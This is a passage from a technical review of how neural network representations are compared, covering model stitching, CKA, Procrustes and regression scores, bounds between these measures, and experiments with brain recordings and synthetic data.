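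Now suppose that the receiver's later layers use the second unit to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes. R² and CKA stay the same, because A and B haven't changed. But the stitched network performs at chance, because A contains no information about the setting. If the networks swap roles, B becomes the sender and the task becomes A's, which is to tell cats from dogs. Stitching then succeeds, because B contains u₁. Swapping the networks changes both the activations available and the task they are used for, so the two penalties can differ widely.

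When the receiver's later layers are linear, they use only certain combinations of B's units, written BV. An exact stitch then requires AWV = BV, so A must contain BV but need not contain the rest of B. In this sense, stitching tests containment for one receiver and one task.

### Networks that stitch despite a low CKA

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and called their hybrid networks "Franken-CNNs". Some of these came close to the accuracy of the original networks, according to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021). Early layers could work even when the network they came from had learned a different task.

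Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks learn similar representations. They trained two copies of each of six network designs from different starting weights and stitched each pair at various depths. Replacing the receiver's front layers with the sender's raised its error on CIFAR-10 by at most about three percentage points. When they used an untrained sender as a control, the error rose a lot for stitches at later layers but only a little at the earliest ones, so a successful stitch at an early layer is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

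They also compared stitching with CKA:

| Networks compared | Stitching | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR and a network trained with labels | Penalty of at most 3 points | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer |
| Trained on different numbers of images | A sender trained on more images improved the receiver | As low as 0 |
| Different widths | A wider sender improved the receiver, but not the reverse | 0.7 to 0.9 |

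In the second row, the two measures come from different pairs of networks. The stitching result is for a receiver trained on 10,000 images and its best sender, which was trained on 25,000. The lowest CKA is between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images.

CKA can be low for stitchable networks because it depends on directions that the receiver doesn't use. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 random units to a representation. If the original has 10 directions, each with the same variance as each random unit, the CKA between the old and new versions is 10/√(10 × 1,010), or 0.10. A stitching layer can give the random units a weight of zero. CKA can also be low because two networks carry the same patterns at different strengths, as in case (c), but a linear stitching layer can correct for that.

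High similarity is more informative about stitching than low similarity. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment can bound the stitched network's error.

Csiszárik and colleagues found that stitching also worked between networks trained on different data. They sent activations from a network trained on ImageNet into one trained to recognize 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. Even at the last layer they stitched, the hybrid reached 97% of the receiver's accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer for each attribute reaches 88%, which makes the result less impressive.

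### Two ways to train the stitching layer

These results came mostly from training the stitching layer on the task, a method known as task-loss matching. It chooses the weights W that minimize the error of h(AW), measured against either the correct labels or the receiver's own output probabilities. The alternative, direct matching, ignores the task and minimizes

$$\lVert AW-B\rVert_F^2$$

This is the regression used to compute R²(A→B). The researcher can report how well it fits, or run AW through the receiver's remaining layers and report the accuracy.

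The two objectives weight errors differently. Let $e_k$ be the k-th row of AW − B, the error in the activations for input k. If the training targets are the receiver's own output probabilities, small errors raise the loss by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k e_k H_k e_k^\top$$

The matrix $H_k$ describes how strongly the receiver's output responds to a change in each direction of its activations. Errors along a direction that doesn't affect the output contribute nothing, however large they are. Direct matching amounts to replacing every $H_k$ with the identity matrix, so errors of the same size count equally in all directions.

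Csiszárik and colleagues compared task-loss matching with direct matching on pairs of networks with different starting weights. In ResNet-20, task-loss matching nearly restored the receiver's accuracy at most layers and reached 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at several.

In one of their smaller networks, they started from the direct-matching solution and continued training on the task. As the task loss fell, the R² and CKA between the stitched activations and the receiver's own also fell. R² had to fall because direct matching had already maximized it on the training data, but the method did not require CKA to fall.

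They then stitched a network to itself, using a stitching layer that initially left the activations unchanged, and added a penalty for high CKA. Training lowered CKA to below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. A receiver can therefore work well with activations that differ considerably in geometry from its own.

### Activations that the receiver never produces

Task-loss matching doesn't require the stitched activations to resemble the receiver's own, and the loss is sometimes lower when they don't. Suppose the receiver computes the probability that the photograph shows a cat as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ), where b is the activation of its animal unit. With its own activations of ½ for cats and −½ for dogs, its average loss is 0.47. If the stitching layer outputs ten times these values, 5 and −5, the loss falls to 0.007. But the receiver's earlier layers never produce 5 or −5, and as predictions of its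 real activations these values have an R² of −80.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a sign of this problem by stitching layers at different depths. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tried all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, even if the two were far apart. Connecting early sender layers to late receiver layers worked much less well. The researchers had expected each layer to match only one or two others.

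They suggested that the sender's late layers might keep far more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or that the stitching layer might "hack" the receiver with unrealistic activations that happen to give the right answer. To test the second explanation, they compared stitching layers trained on the task with others trained to match the receiver's activations. The task-trained layers typically produced larger errors, but not by the orders of magnitude they had expected, so the test was inconclusive.

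A late sender layer has already separated the classes, so a stitching layer can succeed just by moving each class to a region that the receiver's remaining layers label correctly. Those layers may even help by processing the representations further. If the sender layer is early, the classes aren't yet separated, and a linear map into a late receiver layer can do little to separate them.

#### Comparing the two objectives

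Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested the second explanation more directly. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between copies of a network. They also ran it within a single network, where each layer should match itself best. The table shows how often each method found the expected layer.

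| Method | Same network: ResNet | Same network: transformer | Other copy: ResNet | Other copy: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by fit | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time for the transformers, which have twelve.

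They also trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from abnormal ones. With task-loss matching, the detector could usually tell stitched activations from real ones, often perfectly, even though the stitched networks were accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself, starting from a map that changed nothing. With direct matching, stitched networks that performed well had normal activations.

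Balogh and Jelasity conclude that task-loss matching is misleading as a similarity index. Their test within a single network is a weaker objection to stitching when it is used as a one-directional test. If a later layer carries everything the receiver needs in a more convenient form, the receiver may well perform better with that layer than with its own. The detector results are a more serious objection because they show that a stitch can succeed without reproducing the receiver's normal activations.

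Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching is still suitable for showing a lack of functional similarity, because a failed stitch has failed even though it could use abnormal activations. But a stitch can also fail because training gets stuck. Csiszárik and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when training started from random weights, whereas starting from the direct-matching solution worked consistently. Failure is therefore better evidence of incompatibility if training started from that solution.

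### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can be stitched successfully even if they use different information. They gave each handwritten digit its own background color, so a network could identify the digit from either its shape or its background. They trained some networks to use only shape and others only color by randomizing the other cue during training.

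When Smith and colleagues trained the stitching layer on images with both cues, the color network's activations worked at every layer they tried in the shape network, and the hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone. The color network might have passed on some information about shape without using it, so they removed the digits. They sent activations for plain colored squares into a network trained on gray digits, and trained the stitching layer to assign each color to a digit. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

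Stitching worked even when the sender's activations were noisy copies of one random vector per class. The next table gives the percentage of inputs that the stitched network classified correctly for this and other pairings in larger networks. The last column is the receiver's own accuracy. Stylized ImageNet changes the textures in the photographs so that networks have to rely on shape.

| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before classifier | Receiver alone |
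|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 5 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15 | 25 | 76 | 88 | 78 |
| ImageNet → stylized ImageNet | 58 | 62 | 70 | 74 | 60 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 11 | 18 | 45 | 49 | 76 |

In the birdsong row, the sender processed photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and the stitching layer learned to assign each class to one of ten bird species. The stitched network beat the receiver only when the stitching layer was placed just before the classifier. Stitching there is almost the same as training a new linear classifier on the sender's last layer, so the result shows only that the sender separates its own classes well. The comparison with the receiver in the first row also favors the stitched network, because well-separated clusters are much easier to classify than photographs.

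Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to this separation. When a representation is well clustered, the stitching layer can learn from the labels which class each cluster should map to, whatever the clusters originally represented. When they added more noise to the random clusters, the clusters overlapped and accuracy fell. They also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that the correct answer for a 7 was 8. Stitching succeeded here too, especially in the later layers.

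Several of these experiments depart from normal practice by training and testing the stitching layer on a task that the receiver never learned. Smith and colleagues did this to rule out leaked information. The first experiment with colored digits, however, follows the usual procedure. It matters in practice because real training images often contain shortcuts of this kind.

They are also evidence against the idea that if a stitch improves the receiver, the sender's representation is better. The color network improved the shape network, but the shape network also improved the color network at some layers, and they can't each be better than the other. Both results could still be right about containment, since two representations can each supply what the other's receiver needs. But stitching the shape network to itself also raised its accuracy, so some of the improvement must come from training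 an extra layer.

### Testing inputs that the sender can't tell apart

Shortcuts mislead a stitching test because the sender's cue and the receiver's cue always occur together in the data. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose training the stitching layer on inputs that separate the cues. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents the new image, x′, almost exactly as it represents x:

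$$\frac{\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\le\rho$$

Here f is the sender up to the stitch and ρ is a small tolerance. They then train the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's response to x′ and test it on ordinary images.

Suppose every cat in the training photographs is indoors and every dog is outdoors. The sender represents only the animal, and the receiver's task is to identify the setting. An ordinary stitching layer learns to turn "cat" into "indoors" and scores perfectly. But the sender's activation is the same for an indoor cat and an outdoor cat. If x′ is equally likely to be either, the receiver's response is "indoors" half the time and "outdoors" half the time, so the stitching layer can do no better than chance.

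The method needs the receiver's response as the training target. If the target were the original label of x, replacing x with x′ would make little difference, because the sender's activations for the two are nearly the same. As a check, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained on the original labels and got much the same results with the generated images as with ordinary ones, which indicates that the generated images preserve what the sender represents.

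In one experiment, four ResNet-18 senders supplied activations to a single receiver trained on CIFAR-10. One sender was the receiver itself, another had different starting weights, a third was trained with SimCLR, and the fourth had learned to classify images by a colored pixel that gave away the class. The score was how closely the stitched network's output probabilities agreed with the receiver's. With ordinary stitching, all four senders scored highly in the deep layers, even under direct matching. With the generated images, scores fell more sharply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and the score for the pixel-based sender quickly fell to chance.

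A second experiment gave the stitching layer a pixel cue that was absent from both networks' training data. Ordinary stitching used the cue under every objective, so direct matching alone does not prevent shortcuts. Using the generated images greatly reduced reliance on the cue.

Ordinary stitching had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial images were functionally similar to standard ones, but the new method revealed differences between them. The adversarially trained networks agreed with one another more than any other combination of networks did.

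Athanasiadis and colleagues call this a test of forward and backward compatibility. "Backward" refers to going from the sender's activations back to the inputs that could have produced them, not to swapping the sender and receiver. The test is still one-directional, because it doesn't penalize the sender for distinguishing inputs that the receiver treats alike, but it checks for differences that the original images can't reveal.

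The generated images may look nothing like photographs. A receiver may respond oddly to them even if it uses the same cues as the sender on natural images, which would make the networks seem less similar than they are. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth exists for functional similarity, so they judged the method by whether its results agreed with intuition. They tested it only on image classifiers.

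### The stitching layer as a form of regularization

The design of the stitching layer, like the penalty in regression, determines which differences between the networks the map can remove. Bansal and colleagues point out that one could choose the invariances of the stitching penalty by restricting the layer to, for example, only reorderings or only rotations. At the other extreme, a test that trains all the receiver's remaining layers can fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one, because those layers can relearn the task.

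The effect of limiting the stitching layer's rank depends on the objective. Suppose A = [u₁, u₂] and B = [u₁, 3u₂], where u₁ encodes the animal and u₂ the setting, and the receiver uses only the animal. If the stitching layer can pass on only one pattern, direct matching keeps the setting, because it accounts for 90% of B's variance. R² is then 0.9, but the stitched network performs at chance. Task-loss matching passes on the animal instead, so the network is always right even though R² can be no higher than 0.1.

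Csiszárik and colleagues found this difference in trained networks. With maps of rank 4, 8 and 16, task-loss matching gave clearly higher accuracy than direct matching. They concluded that the variance along a direction doesn't show how much useful information that direction carries. When they used a lasso penalty to set 80% to 90% of the map's weights to zero, direct matching lost most of its accuracy, while task-loss matching still found a workable map.

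The length of training also matters. In a linear model, gradient descent learns first from the source directions with the most variance, so stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. Smith and colleagues trained their larger networks' stitching layers for only 20 passes through the data, and suggest that longer training might have allowed random clusters to work at earlier layers. Bansal and colleagues rescaled each of the sender's channels to the same variance before the stitching layer, which makes low-variance channels easier to use, much as rescaling a source changes the effect of λ.

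Unlike a ridge penalty, the task loss also changes the weight of each direction in the target, from its variance to its effect on the receiver's output. Two stitching scores can therefore differ even if the networks and the stitching layer's form and rank are the same.

### Driving a network from brain recordings

A brain can also be the sender. Sexton and Love (2021), in *Directly interfacing brain and deep networks exposes non-hierarchical visual processing*, mapped brain recordings linearly onto the activations of a layer in VGG-16, an image classifier, and ran the network from that layer on without the image as input. They used two sets of human fMRI recordings and one set of recordings from macaque V4 and IT, fitted the map mainly by direct matching, and tested it on images left out of the fit.

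Forward prediction usually matches early visual areas to early network layers and late areas to late layers. Sexton and Love found this pattern when they predicted the monkey recordings from the network. But when they fed the recordings into the network through a learned map, every brain area, even V1, worked best with the late layers. Standard classifiers trained directly on the fMRI recordings performed at chance, so the network's trained layers helped extract the object's category. Training the map on the task gave the same overall pattern with lower accuracy.

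They concluded that every area carries information about object category, even if most of its variance reflects simpler features, and suggested that late areas send this information back to early ones. In the monkey recordings, V4's overall activity first helped to predict IT's, as expected if signals travel forward. The ability to drive the network showed the opposite order, with influence running first from IT to V4.

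The preference for late layers could also arise from the limits of the recordings. A few hundred noisy measurements may be enough to indicate an object's category but too few to reconstruct the detailed activations of an early layer. The published version, *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (2022), replies that each network unit has its own regression, so the number of units in a layer shouldn't matter. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the recordings still have to carry information about all the directions along which those units vary.

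More persuasive evidence comes from a control experiment in which Sexton and Love replaced the recordings with 1,200 principal components of the images' pixels. The network then performed best when they used an early layer, so the method doesn't always favor late layers. But the pixel components contain no measurement noise, so the control doesn't show how well an early layer would work with recordings from a brain area that matched it. Adding realistic noise to the pixel components, and reducing their number to match each brain area, would test this.

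## What a high score on one measure guarantees about another

Published comparisons often report only one or two measures, so it helps to know what a high score on one implies about the others. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two representations with a near-perfect CKA must also match well after a rotation. How close to 1 the CKA must be depends on the variance spectrum. Cloos and colleagues found that representations with a CKA of 0.9 can still have a wide range of Procrustes scores, which measure the match after rotation.

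### From CKA to Procrustes and regression

If CKA is exactly 1, the tables AAᵀ and BBᵀ are proportional. A and B then differ only by a rotation and a scaling, so Procrustes similarity, CCA and both R² scores also equal 1. For a CKA slightly below 1, the proof in *Contravariance Theory* has four steps:

1. Rescale A so that the two tables have the same Frobenius norm. CKA is the cosine of the angle between them, so the squared distance between the tables is 2(1 − CKA)‖BBᵀ‖_F².
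2. Apply the Powers–Størmer inequality, which limits the squared distance between B and the best rotation of A to the nuclear norm of the difference between the tables. For single positive numbers, it reduces to (a − b)² ≤ |a² − b²|.
3. Replace the nuclear norm by the Frobenius norm. If the difference has rank r, its nuclear norm is at most √r times its Frobenius norm.
4. Note that regression could choose this rotation and scaling as its linear map, so its error is no larger.

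Dividing the result by B's total variance gives

$$1-R^2(A\to B)\le\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{D_B}}$$

where D_B is B's effective dimensionality and r is at most the sum of the two ranks. The same bound holds for R²(B→A) with D_A in place of D_B.

The third step is why a CKA of 0.995 may not be enough. Let A have one direction of variance 100 and a hundred directions of variance 1, and let B contain only the first direction. Then CKA is 0.995 and R²(A→B) is 1, but Procrustes similarity is 0.707 and R²(B→A) is 0.5. B lacks half of A's variance, but that half is spread over a hundred directions, so it adds little to the sum of squared variances that CKA uses. The bound guarantees an R²(B→A) of at least 0.497, which is close to the actual value. Guaranteeing 0.9 with the same D_A and r would require a CKA of at least 0.9998.

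No fixed threshold works for every spectrum. In each row below, B again holds only A's strongest direction, and R²(A→B) is 1.

| Variance of A's strongest direction | Number of directions with variance 1 | CKA | Procrustes | R²(B→A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.302 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.01 |

When both spectra are flat and the ranks are equal, a much lower CKA is enough to guarantee a given R². The two scores are then equal, as derived earlier, so a CKA of 0.9 means an R² of 0.9. *Contravariance Theory* also proves a stronger bound for representations that have the same fixed rank and no very weak directions, in which the prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1 − CKA instead of its square root.

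The guarantee extends to ridge regression if the penalty is small. The rotation in the proof incurs a ridge penalty of at most λτ² per source unit, where τ is the scaling factor. The squared error of the ridge fit exceeds that of the rotation by at most this penalty summed over all source units. The bound applies to the inputs used for fitting, so it doesn't guarantee a high score on new ones.

### Perfect prediction with a CKA near zero

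Even perfect regression scores do not guarantee a high CKA. Case (c) had perfect regression scores and a CKA of 0.020, but its two networks carried the same patterns at different strengths. *Contravariance Theory* gives another example, in which every unit is equally strong and the two networks compute the same function.

Start with a layer of two units, one with the animal pattern u₁ and the other with the setting pattern u₂. Network A has M copies of the first unit and one of the second. Network B has one copy of the first and M of the second. In each network, the next layer divides the original unit's outgoing weight equally among its copies, so both networks give the same output for every input. Each layer also predicts the other perfectly. But the tables are

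$$AA^\top=M\,u_1u_1^\top+u_2u_2^\top,\qquad BB^\top=u_1u_1^\top+M\,u_2u_2^\top$$

and CKA is 2M/(M² + 1). That is 0.198 for ten copies and 0.020 for a hundred. Regression can ignore the copies by dividing its weights among them, whereas CKA counts each copy as additional variance.

A low CKA is weak evidence that two networks compute different things, because CKA can also be low when they represent the same features with different numbers of units.

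### Synthetic data that raise one score

Cloos and colleagues asked what a dataset must contain to get a high score against neural recordings. They used five sets of recordings from monkeys:

| Recordings | Brain area | Neurons or sites | Variable to decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mante and colleagues, 2013 | Prefrontal cortex | 727 | Whether to attend to color or motion |
| Siegel and colleagues, 2015 | Frontal eye field | 1,220 | Whether to attend to color or motion |
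| Hatsopoulos and colleagues, 2007 | Motor cortex | 141 | Direction of reach (8) |
| Majaj and colleagues, 2015 | Inferior temporal cortex | 168 | Object category (8) |
| Freeman and colleagues, 2013 | V1 and V2 | 205 | Texture or noise |

For each set, they adjusted random noise until one similarity score was close to 1, as in the two-component test described earlier. During the adjustment, they trained linear classifiers to decode the task variable from the synthetic data. The regression score measured how well the synthetic data predicted the neural data.

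#### What the synthetic data encoded

The score that indicated a good match varied by measure and dataset. For each measure, Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which decoding accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to the accuracy of the neural data. In the Mante recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For Procrustes, it was about 0.5 in the Mante recordings and 0.8 in the Siegel recordings.

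For the Siegel recordings, synthetic data optimized for CKA or unpenalized regression never reached the decoding accuracy of the neural data, even with scores near 1. The same was true of data optimized for cross-validated ridge regression at some values of λ. In a shorter version of the paper, Cloos and colleagues compared the measures at a score of 0.9. The data optimized for CKA encoded all four task variables less well than the neurons did, while the data optimized for Procrustes encoded them as well as the neurons did.

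That comparison favors Procrustes because the two scores are on different scales. The Procrustes score was angular, 1 − (2/π) arccos(P), where P is the Procrustes similarity defined earlier. An angular score of 0.9 requires a P of 0.988, whereas the CKA score of 0.9 was an ordinary cosine. The full paper also tests angular CKA, which was more sensitive to weak components than ordinary CKA.

Cloos and colleagues found that some synthetic datasets allowed better decoding than the recordings they were optimized to resemble, but didn't explain why. The optimization might have removed noise, though deleting the weakest principal components from the neural data didn't produce the same improvement.

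#### Which components each measure captured first

The neural recordings gave the same pattern as the two-component test. The synthetic data captured the strongest component first, and the weaker ones at much lower scores under Procrustes than under CKA. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same variance spectrum, each component appeared at nearly the same score as before. The order in which components appear therefore depends mostly on the spectrum rather than on anything specific to the brain.

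A simple calculation explains the difference between the measures. Take a dataset A and replace its k-th component with noise of equal variance. If the noise is nearly uncorrelated with the other components, the similarity between the original and the altered dataset is

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},\qquad P\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

where the $a_i$ are the squared singular values of A. The predictions closely matched the scores on all five sets of recordings. For a dataset with only two components, replacing the weaker one gives:

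| Variance in the replaced component | CKA | Angular CKA | P | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.845 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

If the task variable lies in a component with 10% of the variance, a dataset can lose that variable entirely and still have a CKA of 0.988. Converting CKA to an angle makes the loss easier to see, but angular Procrustes still falls further.

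#### Rankings of recurrent networks

Cloos and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step over time, on the tasks from the Mante and Siegel experiments. They combined three architectures with three activation functions and compared each network with the matching recordings. The networks that scored as most similar to the brain differed from one measure to another.

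Whether the networks did well at all also depended on the measure. Most networks scored above one or both of two baselines on some measures and below them on others. The first baseline compared separate groups of neurons from the same recordings. The second compared the recordings with a version averaged over all experimental conditions, which kept how each neuron's activity changed over time but removed everything specific to the task. These results don't show which measure is right, but a network must at least beat the second baseline to support a claim about the task.

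### Whether a high Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA

Cloos and colleagues adjusted synthetic data toward two target scores at once, over a grid of targets, to find out which pairs of scores can occur together. They used the Siegel recordings as the reference. Whenever angular Procrustes reached 0.9, CKA and R² without a penalty were both above 0.9. But data with a CKA or R² of 0.9 could have a wide range of Procrustes scores. The cross-validated ridge regression score could take almost any value at any Procrustes score.

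P² is the share of variance that a rotation with scaling explains. An unrestricted linear map explains at least as much, so R² without a penalty is at least P² in both directions, for any data. A P of 0.95 therefore guarantees an R² of at least 0.90.

The result for CKA is less general. In 2023, Harvey and colleagues used the ranks r_A and r_B to show that

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}\le P^2\le\min(r_A,r_B)\,\mathrm{CKA}$$

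One paper describes the relationship between the two scores as "rather loose", and in its simulations they could differ by a factor of two or three. If both ranks are 100, a P of 0.9 guarantees only that CKA is at least 0.008.

A year later, Harvey and colleagues derived a tighter bound. Scale A and B to a total variance of 1, and let Δ be the difference between the tables AAᵀ and BBᵀ. Then

$$\frac{4(1-P)^2}{R_\Delta}\le\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2\le\frac{4(1-P^2)}{R_\Delta}$$

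Here R_Δ is the participation ratio of the absolute values of Δ's eigenvalues, and it is always at least 2. The middle term is the average squared difference between linear readouts of A and B whose weights are penalized. A high P therefore guarantees that the readouts are similar, but similar readouts guarantee a high P only if R_Δ is small, meaning that the tables differ along few directions.

Harvey and colleagues present this as a formal version of the finding that high Procrustes similarity implies high CKA. But ‖Δ‖_F² can also be small because the variance is spread over many directions, which makes the entries of both tables small. CKA corrects for the size of the tables. Writing ‖Δ‖_F² in terms of CKA and setting R_Δ to its minimum of 2 gives

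$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\le(1-P^2)\sqrt{D_A D_B}$$

This bound is exact for case (c) but useless when the effective dimensionalities are high. Suppose A has 100 directions of variance 1, and B has the same directions plus one of variance 10. Then P is 0.953 and CKA is 0.707. With 10,000 shared directions and an extra one of variance 1,000, P is still 0.953 but CKA is 0.0995. The extra direction holds about a tenth of B's variance in both examples, but CKA depends on squared variances, and in the second example the extra direction dominates their sum.

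An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 would guarantee a CKA of 0.9 if the two effective dimensionalities were about 4 or less. Many neural recordings have steep spectra, so the pattern in the Siegel recordings may be common. It isn't a general rule, and the gradient search could have missed some possible pairs of scores.

### When linear agreement forces units to match

In the cases so far, a perfect regression score guarantees little about stricter measures. The main theorem of *Contravariance Theory* is an exception. It shows that if two networks each need most of their units to solve their task, and they agree linearly at two adjacent layers, then their individual units must match.

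The theorem concerns each unit's input before the activation function. It requires that, at both layers, an affine map converts A's inputs into B's exactly and without losing information, so R² is 1 in both directions. The units match if each unit in A can be paired with a different unit in B whose input is the same up to a constant factor.

#### Why the units must match

The proof for rectified linear units uses the bend in the activation function at zero, where a unit's effect on the next layer changes abruptly.

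Suppose network A has a layer of two units with inputs x and y, and network B has a layer of two units with inputs x + y and x − y. Each layer's inputs are a linear function of the other's, although no unit in A matches a unit in B. After the activation function, A's outputs bend along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, while B's bend along y = −x and y = x. The inputs to the next layer in each network are weighted sums of these outputs. A linear map between the two sets of inputs can't move a bend, and it can't remove one without losing information. If A's next layer uses both units, the two sets of inputs can't be linear functions of each other.

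For both layers to agree, the bends must therefore lie in the same places. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the input to each unit in A is a multiple of the input to some unit in B. A similar proof shows that the inputs to softplus units must match without rescaling.

#### What makes a task hard enough

A unit counts as used if inputs fall on both sides of its bend, the next layer gives its output nonzero weight, and no other unit bends in the same place. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and let m be the fewest used units that any network of that architecture can have and still reach a given loss. If A reaches that loss, at least m/d of its units must have partners. In a layer of 100 units, this guarantees partners for at least 80% of the units if m is 80, but only 5% if m is 5.

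Real networks never agree exactly, so *Contravariance Theory* also proves an approximate version of the result, in which the number of badly matched units is at most a constant times the square of the combined error at the two layers. The constant depends on the architecture, and the paper doesn't calculate it for any network, so a researcher who measures an R² of 0.9 at both layers can't yet say how many units must match.

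A second theorem removes the need to check adjacent layers. If two networks agree linearly at their last compared layer and have no redundant units, they also agree linearly at the earlier layers, except for certain weights that would almost never occur at random. The paper offers this result as an explanation for the zippering effect seen in trained networks.

#### Assumptions that remain untested

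| Assumption | Needed for | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact linear agreement at two adjacent layers | First theorem | Copies of one network come close before the activation function |
| The task needs most of a layer's units | Both, for a strong result on a given task | An indirect argument from the benefits of larger models |
| No redundant units | Second theorem | A suggestion that brains avoid redundancy to save energy |
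| Training avoids the exceptional weights | Second theorem | A proof that they are rare among all possible weights |

The second assumption matters most for a claim about a particular task. *Contravariance Theory* argues that m/d is often moderate or high. Its evidence is that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. But larger models usually have more layers and more training data too, so their improvement doesn't show how many units any one layer needs. The paper recommends measuring that number by removing units or retraining with narrower layers. It leaves open whether real networks and brains lack redundant units, and whether training favors the exceptional weights.

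In transformers, the theorem covers the attention and fully connected parts of each block but not the residual stream, the running sum to which they add their outputs. *Contravariance Theory* uses this to explain why a 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues didn't find matching units in vision transformers, since a search of the residual stream would miss them.

### Removing geometry that the task doesn't determine

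Ordinary CKA is an exception to the claim in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks. In the example with duplicated units, CKA approaches zero even though every distinct unit has an exact partner.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies the source of this problem, which is that many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function but produce different similarity tables. Building on that work, *Contravariance Theory* divides the table into two parts:

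$$AA^\top=\sum_j\gamma_j\,f_jf_j^\top+\text{(redundant features)}$$

Each $f_j$ is the centered pattern of one distinct unit that the function requires. Its weight γ_j depends on the unit's scale and number of copies, neither of which the function determines. The second part comes from added units that leave the output unchanged.

The proposed correction removes these arbitrary parts before computing CKA. One version drops redundant features and counts each distinct unit once, with equal weight. The other weights units by their role in the computation. With either version, the networks with duplicated units score 1. More generally, the corrected CKA is 1 if the conditions for unit matching hold exactly. Under the approximate theorem, the equal-weight version approaches 1 as the linear errors shrink. Near a perfect match, and under further conditions on the networks, a high regression score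 also guarantees a high corrected CKA.

Equal weighting ignores how strongly each network represents each distinction, which many researchers want CKA to measure. With this correction, the toy networks from the start of this report would score 1 instead of 0.22. The corrected index is better for testing whether two networks use the same features than for testing whether they arrange their inputs similarly.

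The correction can't restore neurons that the experimenter never recorded. Suppose an area has K patches of neurons whose similarity tables are equally large and unrelated, and the electrodes reach only one patch. The CKA between that patch and the whole area is 1/√K, or 0.2 for 25 patches, even though the whole area predicts the patch perfectly. Functional MRI also mixes the signals of nearby neurons, which rescaling can't undo. *Contravariance Theory* does not test whether the correction reduces disagreements between measures on real data, leaving that to later experiments.

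### From a good linear fit to a working stitch

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* extends these guarantees to stitched networks. Let A be the sender's activations and B the receiver's, and let L be the receiver's own mean squared error on its task. Suppose that changing the receiver's activations by some distance changes its output by at most κ times that distance. If e is the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of B from A, some linear stitching layer satisfies

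$$L_{\text{stitched}}\le\left(\sqrt{L}+\kappa\sqrt{e}\right)^2$$

The proof uses the regression map as the stitching layer. The map's errors have a root-mean-square size of √e, and the receiver's remaining layers amplify them by at most κ. If the receiver's own error is L = 0.04, with κ = 2 and e = 0.01, the stitched error is at most 0.16, or four times L. The bound may be very loose in deep networks, because each remaining layer can amplify the errors further. It applies to squared error, not classification accuracy.

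The alignment term in this bound weights the overlaps by the target's variances alone, so it is the numerator of R²(A→B), and e equals B's variance times (1 − R²(A→B)). *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* presents the bound as one based on kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, but CKA limits the stitching error only indirectly, by first guaranteeing a good linear fit. In the example with 101 directions, CKA is 0.995. If the sender is the representation that holds only the strongest direction, and the receiver's task depends on one of the hundred weak directions, no stitching layer can recover that direction.

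A successful stitch doesn't guarantee a high alignment score, as the previous section showed. The theory also shows that when the stitch is just before the classifier, so that the receiver's remaining layers are only a linear readout, the best stitched error equals the lowest error a linear readout of the sender alone could achieve.

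## Experiments that set the measures against one another

Within the bounds in the previous section, the measures can still give very different results for the same pair of networks. To decide which score to trust, researchers have compared the measures on networks for which they think they know the right answer, based on a layer's depth, how well a network performs, or which network produced the data.

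### Matching layers by depth

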